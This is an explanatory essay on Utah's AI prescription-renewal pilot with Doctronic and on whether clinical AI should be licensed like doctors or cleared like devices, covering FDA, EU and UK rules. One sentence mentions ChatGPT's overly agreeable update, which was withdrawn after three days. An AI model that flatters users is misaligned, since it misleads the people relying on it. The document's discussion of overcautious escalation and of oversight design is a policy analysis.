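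Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a doubtful renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. At launch, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal to cover identity checks and record retrieval, according to Medical Economics (2026), although the agreement says users pay nothing for verification.

The identity and prescription checks compare what the patient claims with outside records. Most answers to the medical questions in step 4 are not checked this way. If a patient forgets to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI may have no other way to learn of it.

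### When the doctor steps back

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. By the definition used here, the AI becomes autonomous in the second phase, because a patient may have taken the drug before any doctor reads the case.

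Later accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that only 10% of cases are checked in the second phase. But in an April 2026 letter, the state still described a clinician's review soon after each prescription, as the agreement requires.

The clearest change is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of late October. Each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the Office approves. The FAQ mentions no change to the agreement's terms for the reviews that follow, so they presumably still hold.

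This improves on the old rule, which could have let blood thinners move to the second phase based on 250 renewals that were mostly for allergies and high blood pressure. If only 12 of the 250 had been for blood thinners, finding no harm in those 12 would still have been compatible with harm in as many as 22% of blood thinner renewals.

But the rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third drug, so the 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

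### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Both Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations accepted 91% of them, and either the first or a second doctor accepted 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious. If all the escalations were clinical, 100 requests would divide roughly like this:

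| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

Neither report gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the doctors reviewed 250 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement with the first doctor could plausibly be from 87% to 94%, but if they reviewed 50, it could be as low as 80%.

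The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors assessing their company's main product, though they may have judged fairly. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed its failure to ask an important question.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, such as laboratory results, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. To get an unbiased figure, Doctronic would also have had to give the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had accepted, and count any rejections as disagreements with the AI.

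The Office makes a better argument in its slides for the medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). Doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, so it would be unreasonable to expect 100% agreement. But these figures don't show how the patients fared.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between its AI and its doctors, and the worst rating was "minor-to-moderate". The Office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

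Researchers said flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot persisted after they reported them to the company, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). But Utah's pilot has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks. The Office acknowledges that an outside report identified potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but says the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

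### Tuning out the caution

Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could help the 9 patients in 100 whom the AI escalated needlessly, but it might also approve renewals for some of the 19 whom it was right to escalate. The Office says it isn't rushing to make the AI less cautious.

The Office also says in its FAQ that it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's prices. The company charges $4 for a renewal, but if the AI does not clear a request, the patient can get a free video visit with a doctor, which normally costs $39.

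Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor, gives a related warning in TechTarget about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product substantially once people have accepted it. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes. If Doctronic makes its AI less cautious, the cases it reviewed under the old settings will be weaker evidence about the new ones.

### What 1,250 clean cases would prove

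By the 3/n rule derived earlier, 250 cases without harm would be consistent with a true rate of harm of up to 1.2%, or about 1 patient in 83. If the 1,000 patients in the second phase also came to no harm, the limit would fall to 0.24%. At that rate, if Doctronic then renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month, up to 24 of them could be harmful. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without harm, 24 times as many as the agreement requires before doctors check only a sample.

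The rule also gives the first 250 cases too much weight as evidence. A doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so an absence of injuries would reflect the combined performance of the AI and the doctor. To judge the AI alone, reviewers would have to count the recommendations that would have harmed someone without the doctor's review.

Monthly sampling can miss many harmful renewals. Suppose a month's renewals include 10 harmful ones and doctors check a random 5%. The sample has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of containing none of the 10. With a 10% sample, the chance is 35%. Both figures assume that doctors recognise every harmful renewal they check. A doctor who catches only 3 errors in 10, like the one in the earlier example, would find none of the harmful renewals in 86% of months with a 5% sample. The state could do better for the same effort by checking blood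 thinners more often than allergy pills.

The state might also learn of harm through complaints from injured patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome it becomes aware of, but sets no schedule for contacting patients to check for such outcomes. Someone who bleeds internally after a renewal may go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of the pilot.

### The medical board objects

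The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, says it learned of the pilot only after its launch. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions, and that patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated drug for years.

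The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. It also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board addressed this complaint on 21 May by unanimously ratifying the letter in an open meeting, although two of the members present had not signed it.

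The state's reply gave a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it does not answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI's renewals go to the pharmacy before any doctor reviews them.

However, the board may be comparing the AI with an unusually careful doctor. Many doctors renew long-term drugs with little review, and an AI that asks about side effects every time could be more thorough. Utah's pilot can't show whether the AI is more thorough, because the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison with patients who renew in the usual way.

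The board's chair, Alan Smith, raised a more specific objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a condition that causes internal bleeding, and Smith often finds that patients' health has changed after six months. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that five AI specialists oversaw the pilot at the time and that none was a doctor.

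The criticism has improved the pilot. In May the Office proposed that the AI ask patients about signs of bleeding before every renewal of a blood thinner and escalate if they report any. These patients would also see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic has since dropped flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that worried board members, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. The Office and the board now have a joint working group. But the need for these changes suggests the review before launch was not thorough enough.

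The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless clear, independently validated evidence shows that they are safe. The state could collect much of that evidence without exposing patients to unsupervised AI decisions. It could have independent doctors decide on each request before seeing the AI's recommendation, then track how the patients fare.

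### Pharmacy records and medical records

Critics also want the AI to see the records that patients' own doctors keep. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts much of their case in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant. The Office also concedes that the missing information is most useful in managing long-term illness, which is the pilot's purpose.

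The Office still recommended against requiring patients to share their records. Doctors who work by video often renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see, and Utah pharmacists may give a 30-day emergency supply without a prescriber's approval. An estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. The Office preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and ask those who refuse why.

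The comparison with ordinary practice is fair up to a point, but an emergency supply is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again. The Office also argues, less convincingly, that the list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. But the list includes metformin, which the Office cites in its own memo as a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

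The memo also proposes requiring current blood tests for three drugs that prevent clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Requiring records for a few risky drugs seems better than requiring them for every drug or merely encouraging them. A patient without a regular doctor could still renew an allergy pill.

### The name on the prescription

Every renewal carries a doctor's name. In its FAQ, the Office presents this as a guarantee that someone is accountable, and says the licensing standards for that doctor are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, the Division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the doctor named on the label could therefore be someone who did not make the decision and would not face discipline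 for it.

An injured patient could still sue, since the agreement waives no legal remedies. But the Office found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which would usually mean $200 for someone paying $4 per renewal. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

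### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has approved more pilots without waiting for Doctronic's to finish. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and August AI also has a renewal pilot. Expect Fitness is allowed to assess patients and give them physiotherapy exercises. Nolla Health's AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne in adults and write a first prescription for a cream or gel, not just a renewal. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

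Unlike Doctronic's agreement, the newer ones set pass marks. Legion's terms come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's from the Office's FAQ.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Doctors who review each prescription at first | One | One | Two |
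| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% in 250 requests | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops |
| Next stage | Review of every decision for 1,000 patients | Review of 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly reviews after prescribing |
| Long-term checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month, plus all reported injuries and disagreements |

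Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first pass mark. The comparison is rough because Legion's AI handles a narrower range of drugs and the state may count agreement differently. Still, it is odd that the pilot with the longest list of drugs began without a pass mark.

Nolla's pass mark is lower than Legion's, even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. The lower mark is defensible because the wrong acne cream is unlikely to do lasting damage, whereas a patient who becomes manic on an antidepressant needs help quickly. Nolla must also report a severe injury within 24 hours, and two doctors would then again have to approve every prescription.

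The Office had about 40 more proposals to assess when it prepared its slides for the board. It now sends proposals to clinicians outside the Office and to the board's working group, and says third-party evaluators will also vet new ones. It also says auditing firms and academic health organisations check the decision logs of pilots such as Nolla's, which would remove the main weakness of Doctronic's data.

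An independent evaluation of Doctronic's own results had begun by August, but no findings appear to be public yet. The company's 12 months ended in October. Late that month, the Office's FAQ still described any extension as a decision the Office had to make.

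## Should AI clinicians be licensed like doctors or approved like devices?

Utah could let an AI renew prescriptions because American states decide who may practise medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, decides which medical devices companies may sell. A surgeon needs a state licence, while the FDA regulates the company that makes the scalpel. An AI clinician resembles both the surgeon and the scalpel, because a company sells it and it makes decisions that states normally reserve for licensed people.

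### How the FDA approves software

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and expects more evidence for the riskier ones. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device, as LumineticsCore was in 2018, can take the separate De Novo route. The riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

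This system suits narrow tools because the company must state what its device is for, and the FDA can judge whether the evidence supports that use. LumineticsCore checks one kind of photograph for one disease, so a trial of 900 people could cover most of what it does, but no trial could cover everything patients might ask a chatbot. Penn LDI adds that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and others may supply plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for the result.

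Updates also cause problems. A company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. It can avoid this by giving the FDA a "predetermined change control plan" to review along with the device. The plan describes future changes and how the company will test them. But a company cannot plan for changes that the supplier of its AI model makes without telling it.

Few generative AI products have been through this process. The Congressional Research Service found none that the FDA had authorised. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a blog post from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, names one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. The two sources may differ because UpDoc's language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol makes the decisions and a clinician supervises.

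### Software that escapes review

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the device rules. To qualify, the software must let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify.

The FDA revised its interpretation of this exclusion in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation. STAT's opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take patient histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. Both could be right, since a small rule change can exempt many products.

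The exclusion requires that a doctor be able to review the advice, but not that the doctor actually review it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms could have rejected them.

An autonomous system cannot use this exclusion, because no clinician reviews its recommendation before it takes effect. The January changes kept FDA oversight of software that replaces clinical judgement or influences time-critical care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). The exclusion also does not cover software that advises patients directly. But the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules, and Law360 reports that some legal experts think it is not enforcing them for chatbots. A state waiver like Utah's does not bind the FDA, which could still act if it considered the software a device.

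### The FDA borrows from medical training

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The public had until 19 October to comment.

The paper rates each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

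The FDA is considering an evaluation modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The company would first run its finished product through benchmarks in up to ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its scope, admitting uncertainty and answering consistently when the wording changes. A system that sent everyone to the emergency department would score badly. The company would then run tests closer to real care, such as trying the product on old patient records, running it in shadow mode, having actors play patients and, for some devices, conducting a prospective trial. The standard could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

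The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which would save its clients money. It argues that a study before launch measures a single version, frozen months earlier, and cannot predict every failure. Both points are true, and most trials are too small to detect rare harms. But the patients who use the product first would bear the risk, and monitoring protects later patients only if someone records what happened to the earlier ones.

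Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency is now trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, in which it may let companies skip authorisation before launch while they collect data from real use. Formal rules for generative AI could take much longer. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

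### A licence for software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI sets out how each part of a doctor's licensing would apply to AI.

Under the proposal, the AI would take national board examinations that test the particular skills it needs. Doctors also need an accredited degree, but the proposal includes no equivalent for AI.

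The AI would then do a residency, working under supervision in nationally accredited "implementation centers", health systems with experience of AI. This could reveal problems that examinations miss, such as patients who leave out important facts.

The licence would set the AI's scope of practice by naming the functions it may perform, the patients it may treat and how much supervision each function needs. It would be narrower than a doctor's licence, which covers medicine in general. That makes sense for software whose abilities are so uneven.

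**Local privileges.** Each hospital would decide which licensed functions to allow, monitor the results and switch the system off if it fell below a set standard. Such checks can reveal serious failures. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than Epic had reported.

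**Retesting.** The AI would retake updated tests every year, and the board would review its clinical results.

A digital licensing board could discipline a system by putting it on probation, demanding a correction, or suspending or revoking its licence. It would also publish a database of disciplined models. Patients could see more about these models than they can about doctors, since the National Practitioner Data Bank is closed to the public.

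The supervising clinician and institution would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or did high-risk work. Developers would become liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. Shifting liability to developers in this way is sensible, but holding supervising clinicians liable could leave them paying for errors they had little chance of catching.

Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board to run the system. The FDA could still assess products before launch, so developers would not need to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

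In 2024 David Blumenthal, a physician and former federal health official, and Bakul Patel, who had led digital health at the FDA, proposed regulating generative AI more like a clinician, with tests and supervised practice. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed version in April 2026. Their version would require an AI to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty exam.

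More than half of human candidates would fail that standard, because it requires at least a median score on every examination. Leading models would probably pass, but Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* argues that passing a board-style examination is no longer a meaningful benchmark. Most of the useful evidence in Bergman's scheme would therefore have to come from the supervised period. In Bergman's example, the AI would treat a set number of patients at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, while clinicians reviewed its work. It might then get a one- or two-year licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

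### The bills

None of the American bills that would license AI clinicians has become law.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 238, the federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 | Let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorises it and the FDA has cleared or approved it | Went to a House committee in January 2025 and seems to have gone no further |
| Iowa House Study Bill 766 (2026) | License companies to provide AI care, including care without supervision | Did not pass |
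| Idaho House Bill 945 (2026) | Create much the same kind of licence | Did not pass; the last listed action was in committee in March |
| Cicero Institute model bill | Give any state a text to adopt | Version 2.1 appeared in September 2026 |

H.R. 238 is short and leaves most details to the states and the FDA. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The two state bills follow a model from the Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) confirms that both failed, and BillTrack50's *H0945* (2026) shows that Idaho's bill reached the legislature only in late March. ALEC, an organisation of state legislators and companies that circulates draft laws, has its own version, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

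Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, the original model, argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do, so states should bring it inside the regulated health system. It also argues that slow regulation prolongs the harm already caused by long waits and hospital closures. These are good reasons to create a route to market, but they do not justify every feature of the one the institute proposes.

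The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would give the licence to a company, with a code showing how independently the company's AI may act. At the two highest levels, the AI could order tests and prescribe anything except controlled substances. Patients would have to be told that an AI was treating them. A company could ask for a higher level by submitting data showing that its AI performed at least as well as a human.

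The board would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the company's data collection needed an ethics review. If the board missed the deadline, the company could get a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. A service that handled 10,000 prescriptions a month could treat 30,000 patients in that time, although no regulator had found it safe.

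The Iowa board would have 11 members, and any rule that materially restricted what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so four members could block it. The bill reserves four seats for experts in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety, and one for a physician. Granting a licence would be much easier, because six members could hold a meeting and four of them could approve the application.

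The August version of Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) cuts the board to nine members and makes it advisory. A state official would make the final decisions on licences. The act keeps the two-thirds rule, so four members could still block a restriction. The governor would appoint all nine members and could remove any of them at any time.

### Objections to licensing

Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but few of their members could judge a language model. The boards would need statisticians and software engineers, whom small states might struggle to hire. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The federation has since called for standards like those for physicians, according to Landi's *Medical boards group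 calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026). This work may help boards agree on what to require, but they will still need people who can check whether a company has complied. A federal body could hire one team to do this for the whole country.

Licensing also depends on the practitioner staying the same. A doctor who learns something new is still the person who passed the examination, whereas a company can replace its model overnight. Annual retesting would be too slow. It would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's overly agreeable update to ChatGPT, which the company began withdrawing after three days. The regulator could instead license a particular version and require the company to test any significant update before patients use it.

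A board might also hesitate to suspend an AI's licence, because hundreds of thousands of people could lose their usual prescriber on the same day. Cicero's bill sensibly requires companies to plan how patients would keep getting care if the service closed.

An industry could also gain control of the board. Nonalgorithmic points out that Cicero's bill promises to protect the public rather than doctors' economic interests, yet its cap on damages, insurance mandates and two-thirds rule serve the interests of AI companies. But Cicero's worry about doctors is reasonable. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. The better remedy is to exclude anyone with a financial stake, whether doctor or investor, because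 making restrictions twice as hard to pass as approvals favours AI companies.

Each state could also adopt its own standard. State legislatures were considering more than 250 bills on AI in health care when Penn LDI interviewed Bergman and Bressman in 2026. Iowa's bill would reduce the conflict by requiring the board to accept most AI providers that have an unrestricted authorisation in another state, unless the board found, for example, that the other state protected patients materially less well. This would spare companies much duplicated work, but could encourage them to apply first in the most lenient state. Doctors avoid this problem because all states rely on the same national examinations. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certificates would bind every state. Only Congress could do this, because a president's executive order cannot override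 state law by itself.

Finally, patients may think a licence means more than it does. They may assume that a "licensed" AI can do what a doctor does, even if the regulator has tested only whether it can renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. The AMA tries to avoid this by authorising an AI system for a defined function without treating it as a practitioner. Its October framework uses the word "licensure" only in that limited sense, according to Nonalgorithmic. *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which the AMA published in November, says that AI cannot be.

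The AMA has an interest in keeping the title for its members, but the narrower wording would also be more accurate for patients. Device clearance can similarly mislead patients, who may take "FDA cleared" to mean that a product improves health when the company may have shown only that it resembles an older product.

### One regulator or two

Device law already places duties on the manufacturer, which is usually the only party that can repair the software. The manufacturer must investigate complaints and report serious injuries to the FDA, and a recall can cover every state at once. In October, groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to extend these duties by making developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers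 are best placed to evaluate their own products.

But the FDA may not have all the powers needed to regulate an autonomous AI clinician. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA can decide whether a product is fit to sell, but it has little say over how clinics supervise it or when they should send a patient to a doctor.

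A state licence cannot simply replace FDA review either. Iowa's bill would have created a class of licence for AI services that don't depend on FDA clearance, by analogy with tests that a laboratory designs and performs itself. In 2025 a federal court in Texas ruled that such tests are professional services, not devices. But trained staff perform those tests, so a court might not extend the reasoning to software that works alone. In that case, a company with only a state licence could be breaking federal law.

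*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) describes licensing as either an alternative or a complement to FDA clearance. The case for using both is strongest for AI that acts alone. If a company wanted its AI to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, the FDA would test the exact version on sale and approve the company's plan for updates. The state would decide which patients the AI may serve, such as adults who have had a kidney test in the past year, and would investigate complaints. If patients were harmed, the state could immediately stop the service within its borders while the FDA determined whether the problem was nationwide.

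The two systems are already growing more alike. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper cites the proposals of both Bergman's team and Patel and Blumenthal. If both systems apply, each regulator might assume the other has checked something that neither has. The state might take FDA clearance as proof that the AI is safe without a doctor, when the company had tested it only with a doctor. A written list of what each regulator has checked would make such gaps easier to spot.

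Hospitals that build their own models raise a further problem, because they might never sell those models. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated.

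### Should a person always decide?

Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring a clinician to make every decision. The consumer group Public Citizen warns that pilots with temporary oversight can quickly turn into autonomous systems with less physician involvement. Utah's agreement plans for such a shift, since doctors are to stop reviewing renewals in advance after a fixed number of cases. A clinician who decides each case can also ask questions the AI left out, and the patient knows whom to hold responsible.

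Emanuel, one of Bergman's co-authors, takes the opposite view. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), he predicts that AI will do better than clinicians at gathering information, making diagnoses and recommending treatment, and that human oversight could then make the results worse. Several experiments with written cases and images already suggest this. A rule that a person must always decide would also do little for Bergman's rural clinic, which has no doctors left.

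Neither argument holds for every task. A doctor's decision adds most when the doctor has examined the patient, and least when the doctor sees only the records the AI has already read. A legislature could therefore require a human decision by default and let the regulator lift the requirement one task at a time, once a comparison shows that patients do at least as well without it.

### Europe and Britain

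The European Union regulates medical AI as a product and does not license it to practise. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess devices. A certificate can allow software to perform a narrow task autonomously. In 2022 ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a certificate to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence.

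The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs such an outside assessment or if it triages emergency patients. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, but a doctor does not have to approve each decision.

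These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk rules, so that device law would govern them instead. Until the duties apply, device law and the new liability rules still protect patients.

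Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under rules based on older European law. These rules let companies certify many low-risk programs themselves. The agency has long planned to put more software into higher-risk classes, which would require an outside assessment. Since 2024 it has also run AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies and regulators work out how to test new kinds of medical AI.

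In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission asked the public whether the current rules were adequate, how to keep patients safe as products change after approval, and how companies, health services and clinicians should share responsibility. The FDA is asking many of the same questions, but it would have to work alongside 50 states, while Britain has one national health service that could apply the answers.
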